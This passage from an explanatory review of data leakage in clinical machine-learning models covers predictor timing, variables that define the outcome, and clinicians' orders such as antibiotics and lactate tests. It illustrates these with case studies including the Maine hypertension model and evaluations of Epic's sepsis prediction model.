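Whether abdominal pain should be a predictor depends on what the model is for. *Decision support tools for pancreatic cancer detection* tested three tools in Australian general practice on patients aged 40 to 100 who had a relevant sign or symptom on record. The tools help decide which of these patients need investigation, so abdominal pain belongs among the inputs. In a programme that offers prevention to people who feel well, a record of abdominal pain is better used to decide who is not eligible.

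### When it happened, when someone recorded it, when it became visible

Once the question is settled, the analyst can check whether each value existed in usable form at the prediction time. A single entry can have three different times. In the invented example below, the model runs at 10:00 on 3 March.

| Item | Happened | Entered in the record | Visible to the model | Usable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
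| Blood glucose | Sample drawn 08:10, 3 March | 11:40 | 12:05 | No |
| Temperature | Taken 09:00, 3 March | 11:30, by a nurse who gives the time as 09:00 | 11:30 | No |
| Pneumonia code | Illness began about 1 March | 14 March, after discharge | 14 March | No |
| Penicillin allergy | Reaction in 2019 | 2019 | 2019 | Yes |

A hospital database extract often contains only one of these times, commonly the earliest, and filtering on it would admit the first three items. Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, call this a temporal leak, meaning that a value is present in the training data at a given time but was not yet in the system then. They accept that some small temporal leaks do little harm, but they advise checking the timestamps of the key predictors while planning the project, since a model that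 makes repeated predictions may not be feasible without them. When the model goes into use, the hospital has to repeat the same extraction on live data, where the glucose result will be missing at 10:00.

Ramadan and colleagues recommend relying only on the storage time, the moment when the record system saved the entry. Developers can then sort each patient's entries by storage time and reconstruct what data the model would have had at each point in the stay. A laboratory may correct a value after it is saved, so Yang and colleagues warn against using the final value in a database in place of the one staff could see earlier.

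When storage times are missing, researchers can instead assume a cautious delay before results become available. *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values*, a study of models that estimate laboratory results in intensive care, withheld all blood results from the current and previous hours because bedside staff might not have them yet.

In a cohort file, the storage time shows when the study team entered a value, which may be years after the visit if the laboratory analysed frozen samples in one batch. The analyst should instead ask whether a clinic using the model could have the value by the end of the check-up. Summary variables need the most suspicion because a column called "ever had high blood pressure" may draw on every wave of the study, including those after the prediction time, as the blood-pressure class in the Australian cohort did. The safest course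 is to rebuild such a column using only the waves up to the prediction time.

### Diagnosis codes from the same hospital stay

Ramadan and colleagues studied how well models could predict death in hospital from diagnosis codes that were not available in time to make the prediction. They used 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients to one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, of which 8,417 (2.0%) ended in death. They trained three kinds of model on only the diagnosis codes from the same stay, without age, vital signs, laboratory results or medicines. They then tested the models on later admissions of patients who were not in the training data.

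The AUROC was 0.976 for logistic regression, 0.973 for XGBoost (a method that combines many small decision trees) and 0.971 for a random forest. All three had higher AUROCs than published models that used the same database and many more kinds of data. In the logistic regression, a code for bleeding around the brain with deep coma multiplied the odds of death by 390, cardiac arrest by 220, brain death by 113 and palliative care by 98. The most important code for XGBoost was the one for a do-not-resuscitate order.

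The code for a superficial injury to the cornea ranked 17th for XGBoost, although it has no obvious connection with death. The researchers suggest that staff who take the trouble to code a scratched eye are probably looking after a stable patient. A reader checking the feature list for suspicious names would have missed this code, but it leaks for the same reason as the brain death code, because both were assigned after the stay had ended.

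The study did not fit the same models to codes that staff knew at admission, so it does not show how much of the 0.976 is due to leakage. Some of the codes describe long-standing conditions, such as diabetes, that a doctor would have known about on the first day. The literature search that found such codes in 37 of 92 models covered only prediction studies on two versions of one public database, and only the 100 with the most citations per year. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that studies on private hospital data do no better, but say they have no evidence for this.

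Many US hospital records flag each diagnosis that was present on admission, but the flag doesn't show which codes are safe to use as predictors. Coders assign it after they have assigned the code, so it is recorded just as late. It also covers conditions that the patient had on admission but staff had not yet diagnosed. The paper describes a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain and turns out to have appendicitis. A coder could correctly flag the appendicitis as present on admission, even though the staff knew only about the pain on the first morning.

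Ramadan and colleagues suggest two legitimate substitutes: codes from earlier admissions, if nobody has since edited them in a dispute with an insurer, and a problem list on which doctors enter each diagnosis with the time. They advise tracing the origin of every other candidate variable with clinicians and the people who run the database, and publishing a short statement of what was available when.

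### Records that stop at different points

A dataset can leak the outcome even when every value was available at the moment of prediction, if the records of cases and non-cases end by different rules. Lasko and colleagues describe a common version, in which the analyst uses each sepsis patient's record from admission to the onset of sepsis. The other patients have no onset, so their records run from admission to discharge. If sepsis usually starts around day four and the other patients go home around day ten, any row from day eight almost certainly belongs to a non-case, and the number of days since admission becomes an excellent predictor. Events typical of the end of a stay, such as taking a patient off the ventilator, become excellent predictors for the same reason.

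The prediction time should not depend on the outcome. The model can run 24 hours after admission for every patient who is still in hospital without sepsis. Alternatively, it can run every 12 hours, with each prediction labeled positive if sepsis begins within the next day. Predictions made more than a day before a patient develops sepsis are then labeled negative, as they would be in use.

Studies that count backwards from the diagnosis must choose a comparable date for people who were never diagnosed. For these people, the 2025 pancreatic cancer study that tried three gaps counted back from the most recent clinical visit, and Jin and colleagues counted back from the end of observation. Both applied the same gap to cases and non-cases, which removes the most obvious difference between the groups. But if most non-cases' dates fall near the end of the database while the diagnoses are spread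 over a decade, a model could still tell the groups apart by anything that changed over time, such as the new diagnosis codes that US hospitals adopted in October 2015. Drawing the non-cases' dates at random from the cases' dates would prevent this. Predicting from an ordinary clinic visit, as Chen and colleagues did, is a simpler way to avoid it.

Even researchers who set out to prevent leakage can let the cutoff for a patient's notes depend on the outcome. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, predicted from clinical notes whether patients would go home the day after spine surgery. For patients who did, the model used only notes from the day of surgery. For those who stayed longer, it used all notes up to two days before discharge. A patient who left on the fifth day could therefore contribute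 notes from the third, and a phrase such as "second day after surgery" could appear only in the notes of someone who had not gone home the next day.

### Notes written once the outcome was in sight

Clinical notes are harder to check than codes because a note with a correct time can describe a decision staff have already made. A surgeon may write on the evening of the operation that the patient is going home tomorrow. Cho and colleagues replaced wording such as "discharge", "by morning" and, in the context of going home, "tomorrow" with a blank marker. They also trained a language model on the unmasked notes to find other words it relied on, and masked those that matched a list of discharge terms.

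The best model's AUROC fell only from 0.92 to 0.91, but three of the four masked models no longer identified any next-day discharges at the usual threshold. The researchers interpreted the lower probabilities as a sign that the models were more cautious and better calibrated. That is hard to believe, because the masked results imply that about 4% of patients went home the next day, while 22% of patients in the test set (88 of 392) did.

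*From Sentiment to Signal*, a 2026 paper on intensive care notes, points out that in notes about dying patients, words about comfort care, family meetings or bereavement support follow from a decision and do not predict anything. It recommends checking that each note was written before the prediction time, removing or flagging passages about later decisions, and repeating the analysis without the last 24 hours of every stay and again without the last 48. For patients who die, however, this also removes the period when a mismatch between the notes and the vital signs, which the paper aims to detect, is most likely to appear.

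## Removing variables that define the outcome

A predictor can leak the label even if it passes every date check. In a health survey, a participant may fill in a questionnaire and have blood drawn an hour later, and the analyst may use both the answers and the blood results to decide whether that participant has diabetes. Because all the entries carry the same date, the analyst can find the leak only by examining the label rule, which turns the recorded data into a yes or no for each person.

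A rule that defines an outcome may have a single clause, such as a questionnaire total above three, or combine several. In *CardioMeta*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognise diabetes, hypertension and cardiovascular disease in NHANES, a US survey that combines interviews with physical examinations. They counted a participant as having diabetes if a doctor had diagnosed it, if the participant took insulin or another diabetes medicine, or if HbA1c or fasting glucose exceeded a threshold.

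A model that receives all these columns can copy the rule, and receiving just one of them is nearly as bad. When one clause is enough, everyone with a high HbA1c is a case, so the share f of non-cases with that flag is zero. The earlier formula for a drug flag then shortens to

AUROC with the flag = s + A(1 − s).

Suppose 60% of diabetes cases have a high HbA1c, the other 40% have lowered theirs with treatment, and a model using the other predictors has an AUROC of 0.70. Adding HbA1c raises the AUROC to 0.88. If the analyst removes HbA1c but overlooks a "diagnosed by a doctor" column that identifies 75% of cases, the AUROC is about 0.93.

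### Writing out the rule

The analyst copies the full rule from the code that produced the label, or from the survey's documentation, and lists every variable in it. The analyst then lists the variables used to calculate those, or calculated from them. For example, a common rule for chronic kidney disease uses the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which measures how fast the kidneys filter blood, and the urine albumin-to-creatinine ratio (uACR), which rises when damaged kidneys let protein through. Laboratories calculate eGFR from serum creatinine, and uACR from urinary albumin and urinary creatinine, so an analyst who removes eGFR and uACR has to remove these three measurements too.

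The last list contains stand-ins, which carry the same information indirectly. Surveys often ask for age at diagnosis only if the respondent reports the diagnosis, so whether that age is blank shows whether they reported it.

| Label | In the rule | Linked by a calculation | Stand-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in a survey | Doctor's diagnosis, diabetes medicines, HbA1c, fasting glucose | Insulin resistance index, metabolic syndrome flag | Random glucose, urine glucose, age at diagnosis |
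| Chronic kidney disease | eGFR, uACR | Serum creatinine, urinary albumin, urinary creatinine | Cystatin C, blood urea |
| Positive autism screen | Total score | Each answer | Score on another autism questionnaire |
| Functional deficit in older people | Walking speed, grip strength, one-leg balance | Walking time, frailty score | Reported difficulty in walking |

A predictor can sometimes be kept even if it is used to calculate the outcome. The usual equations for eGFR include age, and the 2021 version lowers the result by about 0.6% for each year. Two people with identical creatinine can therefore get different labels because one is older. But the label cannot be calculated from age without creatinine, every clinic has the patient's age, and kidney disease is in fact more common in older people. Keeping age is reasonable, although part of its weight in the model comes from the eGFR equation.

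### Checking the rule against the label

Documentation can misstate the rule, so the analyst should also apply the rule to the data and compare the result with the label. *Label leakage unmasked* did this for the two autism questionnaires. In the toddler data, all 728 children who scored above three had a positive label, and none of the other 326 did. In the data on 6,075 older children and adults, everyone with a positive label scored at least six, but so did 1,076 people with a negative label. The auditors concluded that the rule was only approximate in the second dataset.

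The paper's results suggest that an exact rule sets the label, but with a cut-off different from the official one. Several models classified the combined datasets perfectly when the total score was among the inputs, which would be very unlikely if something outside the file affected the label. A cut-off of seven would explain the pattern if those 1,076 people had all scored exactly six. Tabulating the label against every value of the score is safer than testing only the official threshold.

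The auditors then compared three sets of predictors. The AUROC was 1.000 with the score, 0.946 with the ten answers but no score, and 0.766 with only age, sex, jaundice at birth and family history. Removing the score but keeping the answers therefore removed little of the leak. Depression questionnaires that use a cut-off have the same problem.

Even the AUROC of 0.766 is too high, because the auditors had merged a dataset of toddlers, 69% of whom had positive labels, with a dataset of an older group, only about 30% of whom did. A model could gain accuracy by using age to tell which dataset a person came from. Within each dataset, the AUROC was 0.615 for toddlers and 0.733 for the older group.

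An analyst who wants to keep questionnaire answers as predictors can look for a label that wasn't derived from them. Sollis, Wall and Washington (2025), in *Compact subsets of autism screening items predict clinical diagnoses*, trained models on toddlers' questionnaires from New Zealand and Saudi Arabia, with labels based on the questionnaire score, and reduced each model to four questions. When the models were tested on the other country's data, their AUROCs were 0.96 and 0.95. On 252 Polish toddlers with labels from full clinical assessments, they were 0.85 and 0.87. Part of the fall may reflect differences in how the three studies recruited children. The answers are legitimate predictors of the clinical label because the clinicians used other instruments to reach the diagnosis.

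### How much accuracy the rule supplies

Hossain and colleagues compared models with and without the variables that define the outcome. They developed the models on 18,742 NHANES participants and tested them on 8,914 from a later release of the survey. Their main analysis left out HbA1c, fasting glucose and diabetes medicines for diabetes; blood pressure and antihypertensive drugs for hypertension; and reported heart disease or stroke for cardiovascular disease. A second analysis included these variables. The table gives the average AUROC over the three diseases.

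| Method | Without defining variables | With defining variables |
|---|---|---|
| CardioMeta (their neural network) | 0.839 | 0.899 |
| CatBoost (boosted decision trees) | 0.836 | 0.900 |
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 0.832 | 0.902 |
| Plain neural network | 0.809 | 0.881 |

Across the seven methods tested with and without the defining variables, including those variables produced a gain of between 0.060 and 0.072. Without them, the best and worst of the seven methods differed by only 0.030, so the choice of variables mattered about twice as much as the choice of method. Calibration did not reveal the problem, as CardioMeta's average gap between predicted and observed risk was 0.024 without the defining variables and 0.023 with them.

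An AUROC of 0.90 is surprisingly low for models that supposedly had the variables that define the outcome. The cardiovascular label consists of five self-reported conditions, so a model with all five answers should reach an AUROC of 1. The second analysis was probably also missing some of the defining variables. If so, the gain of 0.06 or 0.07 understates the gain from including all of them.

The stricter analysis may still contain leakage. Its published exclusions for diabetes do not mention the doctor's diagnosis, which is part of the rule that defines the disease. After blood pressure and blood pressure drugs were removed, hypertension predictions still relied most on vital signs, medication and medical history, and demographic variables. This may not be leakage, since heart rate is also a vital sign, but checking would require a full list of the remaining columns. CardioMeta also predicts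 all three diseases from one shared summary of the inputs, so a variable that defines one disease has to be removed from the inputs for all three. Otherwise it can still reach that disease's prediction through the summary.

Removing the variables that define the outcome can leave a model that predicts little better than age and sex alone. Mondaca Urrutia, Yáñez-Sepúlveda and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Functional Deficit from Anthropometric and Cardiometabolic Biomarkers*, studied 1,961 middle-aged and older Mexican adults. The outcome was having at least one of three deficits, which were walking slowly, having a weak grip and failing to stand on one leg for ten seconds, and 78.7% of participants met it. The researchers excluded all three tests from the predictors. Logistic regression on the other 20 variables reached an AUROC of 0.751, and none of eight other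 methods did better. Age and sex alone reached 0.734. The researchers attribute many published AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00 for frailty to models that use such tests both as predictors and to define the outcome. That is plausible, though those studies may also differ in their participants and definitions.

### Kidney disease and a doubtful "clean" list

*Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* reports an experiment with a "clean" set of predictors, a set with proxies for the diagnostic measures, and a set with the diagnostic measures themselves. The paper doesn't report the size of its test set, but every accuracy is a multiple of 1.25 percentage points. This is consistent with a test set of 80 people, a fifth of the 400 patients in a public kidney dataset from the University of California, Irvine (UCI). The table shows how many people each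 method classified correctly, assuming a test set of 80.

| Method | Clean | With proxies | With diagnostic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 74 (92.50%) | 78 (97.50%) | 80 (100%) |
| CatBoost | 77 (96.25%) | 78 (97.50%) | 80 (100%) |
| Stacked ensemble | 77 (96.25%) | 78 (97.50%) | 80 (100%) |
| LightGBM | 78 (97.50%) | 78 (97.50%) | 79 (98.75%) |

For every method except AdaBoost, leakage changes the number of people classified correctly by one to three. The 95% confidence interval is about 90% to 99% for 77 of 80 correct and about 95% to 100% for 80 of 80. The experiment is too small to measure the effect with any precision.

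The results without diagnostic measures are more suspicious than the results with them. Early kidney disease usually causes no symptoms, so a model without any diagnostic measure should not classify more than 92% of people correctly. If the data are the UCI set, the way its patients were labelled may explain these results. *Machine learning for classifying chronic kidney disease and predicting creatinine levels* reports that the patients came from a hospital in Tamil Nadu, India, and that kidney specialists labelled them from their history, symptoms, and blood and urine tests. With no written threshold, the specialists may have used almost any column to decide the label.

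Removing creatinine, urinary albumin and blood urea from the 24 variables listed in *Bioinspired hybrid optimisation and deep belief neural networks* still leaves haemoglobin, anaemia, poor appetite and swollen feet. Anaemia is a common complication of chronic kidney disease because damaged kidneys make less of the hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. *Early Risk Factor Prediction in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis* notes that anaemia is less visible in the early stages. Such variables easily separate very ill patients from healthy ones, but they would help much less in finding early disease.

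How to treat proxies is a matter of judgement. The kidney review counts a variable as a proxy if its correlation with a diagnostic measure is at least 0.85 or if it depends on the same kidney function. In studies using the UCI data, the correlations were often only 0.5 to 0.6, but the reviewers still gave the highest proxy score because several such variables together reflect the same loss of function. It seems more useful to ask what each variable measures. Doctors use both creatinine and cystatin C to estimate filtration rate, so a model that excludes creatinine should also exclude cystatin C. Low haemoglobin is an effect of the disease, and whether to keep it depends on the model's purpose, as with other early signs.

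The review also compares published studies. Mean accuracy was 95.48% in the 14 with high leakage scores and 80.16% in the five with low scores. But all eight studies that used the UCI data are in the high group, so the comparison can't separate the effect of leakage from that of the dataset. The review's own experiment suggests that the dataset matters a good deal, because cleaning the predictor list lowered accuracy by 1.25 to 7.5 points and left it far above 80%.

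In *LLM4CKD*, Kabir and Munira (2026) make a fairer comparison by giving language models similar predictors, such as age, hypertension, diabetes and anaemia, in two datasets. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies among cases and non-cases) was mostly between 0.84 and 0.92 on the UCI data. In a community sample of 284 people in Bangladesh, 112 of them with early kidney disease, it was about 0.8 at best. Even that may be too high, because every participant aged 60 or over in the sample was a case, which is very unlikely to be true of the district.

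### Earlier measurements of the same quantity

These kidney models mostly detect disease that is already present. Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026), in *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, sorted 169 studies by timing. They counted a study as predicting future disease only if it had an identifiable starting time, predictors from that time or earlier, a later outcome and a follow-up period. Of the 169 studies, 46 met these conditions and 122 classified current disease.

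A measure that defines a future outcome can be a legitimate predictor if the value used was recorded at or before the prediction time, the person did not meet the threshold then, and a later measurement decides the label. Suppose diabetes is defined as a fasting glucose of at least 126 mg/dL. Of two people without diabetes at a check-up in 2024, one at 120 is more likely to have it by 2029 than one at 85. The clinic has both values in 2024, and neither decides the 2029 label. Removing baseline glucose would discard one of the best legitimate predictors.

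Baseline glucose should be excluded as a predictor if the label means "a high reading at any visit" and the first visit counts, because the baseline reading then helps define the outcome. Glucose also varies from day to day, so a person at 125 mg/dL, just under the threshold, may cross it a month later with no change in health. A label that requires a confirming test reduces this problem. In health records, doctors retest people with borderline results more often, so baseline glucose predicts diagnosed diabetes partly because it affects who gets tested. A cohort that tests everyone on the same schedule avoids this bias.

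The Kidney Failure Risk Equation, which Suleiman and colleagues cite, uses age, sex, eGFR and uACR to estimate the risk of kidney failure in people who already have chronic kidney disease. eGFR and uACR help determine who is eligible, and the outcome is a later event. The review with the clean and leaky tiers instead counts any diagnostic measure as direct leakage, regardless of when it was taken, and gives a high leakage score to a study of Chinese patients with type 2 diabetes that used baseline eGFR and uACR. If those patients did not have kidney disease at baseline, the predictors were valid.

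### When classifying current disease is worthwhile

The exception does not apply to a model of current disease, and such a model is sometimes not worth building without the defining tests, because clinicians could do those tests instead. A nurse can check whether someone walks slowly with a few metres of floor and a stopwatch. Mondaca Urrutia and colleagues found that their model offered a meaningful benefit over testing everyone only if an unnecessary assessment was at least 1.6 times as bad as a missed deficit, which is unlikely when the tests are this cheap and safe.

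Predicting an outcome without the test that defines it is much more useful where that test is expensive or unavailable. Kidney disease often goes unnoticed in rural areas with few laboratories, and treatment can slow it if it is found early. A model that uses easily collected information can help a health worker choose whom to send for blood and urine tests. Without any training examples, the best language model that Kabir and Munira tried on the Bangladeshi sample had a balanced accuracy of 0.79, while five existing screening scores had between 0.76 and 0.81. A simple score may therefore work as well. Either tool must use only predictors that the health worker can collect without a laboratory.

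The choice of people in the test data matters as much as the choice of columns. Hossain and colleagues describe their task as screening, but their diabetes cases include participants who told the interviewer that they had diabetes and so don't need screening. An analyst can leave out everyone with a known diagnosis and label the others by blood tests alone. The AUROC will probably be lower, but it will measure how well the model detects undiagnosed diabetes.

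## Medications, tests and procedures

Prescriptions can still leak the label after an analyst removes every variable that defines it, because a clinician has to reach a conclusion before prescribing. Suppose two men both have a blood pressure of 150/95. The doctor thinks one of them is nervous and asks him to come back in a month. The other has brought high readings from home, so the doctor starts him on lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. The record now holds two identical readings and one prescription. Whether each man has a prescription reflects the home readings and the doctor's impressions, none of which were recorded.

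Referrals, scans, laboratory orders and ventilator use also reflect a doctor's judgement. This makes them strong predictors, often stronger than the measurements recorded alongside them, but a model that repeats the doctor's decision gives the doctor no new information.

### Blood-pressure drugs in a model of new hypertension

*Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2018) used health records covering about 95% of Maine's population. Its model used one calendar year of a person's records to predict whether they would receive a first diagnosis code for hypertension in the next. The training group was 823,627 people with records from 2013, of whom 92,512 received the code in 2014. The test group was 680,810 people with records from 2014, of whom 60,065 received the code in 2015. The software kept 169 of 15,280 candidate variables, including 98 prescriptions.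 The AUROC was 0.917 in the training group and 0.870 in the test group, compared with 0.71 to 0.81 for earlier hypertension models. The model went into use across the state.

Ye and colleagues discussed age, chronic diseases, income and drugs for depression in their text, and put the ranking of the variables in an appendix. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues found that five of the six most important variables in that ranking were lisinopril, hydrochlorothiazide, enalapril, amlodipine and losartan, all popular drugs for high blood pressure.

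The study excluded people with an earlier diagnosis code for hypertension but not people already being treated for it, so people who supposedly did not have hypertension could be taking these drugs. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that some patients with hypertension had no code and treat this as undercounting, but the missing codes also cause the leak. For example, a man who has taken lisinopril since 2009 counts as free of hypertension if his doctor did not enter the code in 2013. If someone enters it at a visit in 2014, he becomes a new case that the model has predicted from his lisinopril.

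Judging by the published numbers, there were probably many such people. The records began in January 2013, leaving one year in which to find earlier diagnoses for the training group and two years for the test group. The number of people aged 65 or over fell from 112,709 in the training group to 46,611 in the test group (59%), while the total fell by 17%. Deaths and moves must explain some of that drop, but it is unlikely that so many older people developed hypertension in a single year. The timing of the diagnoses is further evidence. In the test group, 21,050 of the people with the highest risk scores received the code during 2015, 8,788 of them (42%) in the first three months. One would expect this if the doctor only had to enter a code at the next visit, although very ill people also see doctors sooner than others do.

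The drugs probably do not account for the whole AUROC of 0.870. Doctors also prescribe lisinopril for heart failure, amlodipine for angina and losartan for kidney disease in diabetes, so the critics overstate the case when they write that one such drug is enough for a physician to infer hypertension. Age also matters, because 59% of the test group were under 35 and are easy to tell apart from pensioners. Among people aged 65 or over, the AUROC was only 0.744.

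Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues asked for the AUROC with the drugs excluded from the predictors. They submitted their letter in May 2018, and the journal published it in February 2021 with a notice that the original paper's corresponding author had not responded to an invitation to reply, so the corrected figure remains unknown. UCSB Library's *Data leakage*, a lesson for beginners, now uses the case as an exercise. However, *Predicting hypertension onset from longitudinal electronic health records with deep learning* (Datta, Morassi Sasso and colleagues, 2022) quotes the original figure as a good result and does not cite the critique.

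Datta and colleagues, however, avoided the problem in their own study of 233,895 patients of a New York hospital group. They dated the onset of hypertension to the earliest of three events: repeated high readings, a diagnosis code or a blood-pressure drug. Cases had to meet at least two of these criteria and controls none, and the predictor data ended one or two years before onset. Because starting a blood-pressure drug counted as onset, no patient could be taking one before then.

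With a one-year interval, the New York study's XGBoost model had an AUROC of 0.87 on later patients, the same as in Maine. The drugs may still have made a difference in Maine, because the New York controls were about 17 years younger than the cases, which makes the task easier. The New York study also excluded everyone who met exactly one of the three criteria, and a clinic cannot identify those people in advance.

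*Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* uses the first dispensing of a blood-pressure drug as the label, which makes the drug a label-defining variable. Of 13,519 men without hypertension at the start, 1,310 met that definition within ten years, and 25 baseline variables predicted it with an AUROC of about 0.77.

### Ventilators and intensive care

Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues also trained a model to predict which patients with Covid-19 would be admitted to intensive care. With mechanical ventilation among the predictors, the AUROC was 0.76 and the precision (the share of flagged patients who did enter intensive care) was 0.49. Without it, the AUROC was 0.64 and the precision 0.17. Ventilation usually starts after admission to intensive care, so this predictor mostly recorded events that followed the outcome. By the earlier formula for a drug flag, ventilating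 a third of the admitted patients and nobody else would be enough to raise the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.76.

For a different outcome, such as death, a ventilator already in use is a reasonable predictor, and the difficulty is then timing. Bogdan, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Updated Prognostic Modeling in ICU Patients with Documented Coma or Unresponsiveness*, studied 108 unresponsive patients at one Romanian centre, 71 of whom died in intensive care. One variable recorded the highest level of breathing support in the first 72 hours, coded as 0 for ordinary oxygen, 1 for high-flow oxygen or non-invasive ventilation, and 2 for invasive ventilation. Seventy of the 71 patients who died had reached level 2, compared with 4 of the 37 who survived and moved to a ward. From these counts, the variable alone has an AUROC of 0.94.

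The amount of support a patient will need over the next three days is unknown at admission. Even at 72 hours, this variable partly reflects what the doctors expected, since they may decide against ventilating a patient who is dying. Bogdan and colleagues therefore left it out of their main models, which had an AUROC of 0.822 with admission data, 0.848 with changes in blood oxygen and acidity over 24 hours, and 0.895 with changes over 72 hours.

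The 72-hour blood test has a milder form of the same problem, because whether a patient has a result depends on what happened to them. Results were on file for 70% of the patients who died and 43% of the survivors, many of whom had presumably moved to a ward by then. Adding columns for whether test results existed raised the AUROC only slightly, from 0.895 to at most 0.907, but such columns can matter more in larger datasets.

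The researchers also shuffled the outcomes and refitted a model, which brought the AUROC down to about 0.55. This is evidence that the evaluation was sound. The test could not have exposed the ventilation variable as a leak, because shuffling the deaths also breaks their link with ventilation.

### Sepsis alerts before and after the first order

Hospital alerts for sepsis provide the best evidence on how much a model can depend on clinicians' decisions, because researchers know to the minute when staff ordered each test and drug. Epic Systems, a US company that sells record software to hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018 that hundreds of hospitals adopted. Its inputs included antibiotics. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of them with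 sepsis. The model rescored each patient every 20 minutes, and the researchers took the highest score before a cut-off.

Researchers compared three cut-offs. The earliest was the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate measurement (a blood test that doctors use to judge how severe sepsis is). In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

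| Scores counted | AUROC | Alerts that were right | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Until the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Until the first order as well | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The 0.87 is not clinically relevant because it includes scores from after the patient had met the criteria, which is too late for a prediction. The 0.62 is the kind of result usually published. Before anyone had ordered anything, the model ranked patients no better than chance (0.47).

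The difference of 0.15 may include effects other than leakage, because moving the cut-off also changes other things, such as the amount of data. Sepsis patients had a median of 79 laboratory and medication orders on record by the time they met the criteria, and 22 by the time of the first suspicious order. Kamran and colleagues tried to separate this from the effect of clinicians' decisions by building a simple model that used no orders, only vital signs, nursing scores, demographic data and past visits. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. Subtracting this 0.09 from the Epic model's fall of 0.15 leaves 0.06 as a rough guess at what the orders contributed. Even the simple model may depend on judgement, since nurses more often check patients they are worried about.

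Taking each patient's highest score also gives an advantage to patients with more scores. Half of the sepsis patients met the criteria within five hours, while half of the other patients stayed for more than 86 hours and could collect scores for most of that time. If the scores were pure noise, redrawn every hour, a patient with 5 scores would have a higher maximum than a patient with 86 only 5 times in 91, for an AUROC of about 0.05. Real scores change slowly, so the effect is much weaker, but it may explain how an AUROC can fall below 0.5. When scores are counted up to discharge, sepsis patients have the advantage because they stayed for a median of 268 hours, which may partly explain the AUROC of 0.87. The method is common. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that many validations are done at the patient level, and gives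 a range of AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for external validations of the 2018 model.

The result also depends on which order counts as the first sign of suspicion. The AUROC was 0.61 when the cut-off was the order for fluids and 0.53 when it was the order for a blood culture. Doctors order a culture when they already suspect an infection, so the culture order is the more informative cut-off for evaluating a model meant to raise that suspicion.

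In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The study used a similar cut-off, the time of the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. If none of these was ordered before the patient met the sepsis criteria, the cut-off was the time the patient met them.

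| Health system | AUROC before the sepsis criteria | AUROC before the first order | Median warning before the first order, correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours |

Falls of 0.01 to 0.03 are small, and the second version beat the first at every site. This is good evidence that a sepsis model can work before staff have placed an order. But the two studies defined sepsis differently, so the smaller fall alone does not show how much less the second version relies on orders. Its inputs still include medication administration and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

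The label also depends on clinicians' decisions. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected counted as a non-case even if the model flagged them. Blood tests also affected who was in the study. Epic advises hospitals to discard first-hour scores if there is no blood count yet, and the researchers left out patients who met the criteria in that hour without one. This removed 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site.

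The formal time of onset is often late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the onset time under Sepsis-3, the definition that Wong and colleagues used. The true difference may be smaller, because clinicians answering a survey on sepsis are probably more alert to it than those on a busy ward. But a warning a few hours before the formal onset can easily come after a doctor has decided to treat.

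### An order that is already in the record

A lactate order on a hospital ward is a different problem from insulin in a file of undiagnosed people. Like the abdominal scan in the earlier example, the order passes any date check, but the model can use it only after someone has started to worry about the patient.

Yang and colleagues call this dependence on existing clinical judgement, and distinguish it from leakage because the remedy differs. An analyst can prevent temporal leakage by using only the data as they stood at the moment of prediction, but those data would still include the lactate order. Deleting the order doesn't remove the dependence either, because the worry that prompted it also leads staff to take the patient's temperature and pulse more often. Judgement can also enter through the label, as in the sepsis definition, and treatment can change the outcome that the model is meant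 to predict, as when early antibiotics save a patient who would otherwise have died.

Their remedy is to count only the predictions made before a chosen sign of recognition, but each possible sign has a drawback. A note mentioning a suspicion is written close to the moment of recognition, but doctors write such notes inconsistently. An order has an exact time, but it may come from a routine protocol rather than from concern. The start of treatment is clear but usually late, and a diagnosis code may be days late. They therefore recommend repeating the analysis with several signs and reporting each result. They also warn against subtracting one AUROC from another to measure the contribution of judgement, since a cut-off changes which patients and predictions are compared.

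Yang and colleagues do not ask for suspect variables to be removed, though this standard could make almost any hospital variable suspect. They are concerned about moving a model that relies on orders to an earlier stage of care, or to a hospital where staff order fewer tests. There the inputs will be missing for patients whom nobody has noticed, and a hospital with few experienced staff may have the most of these patients. They suggest first running the model on the new hospital's live data, with nobody acting on its output.

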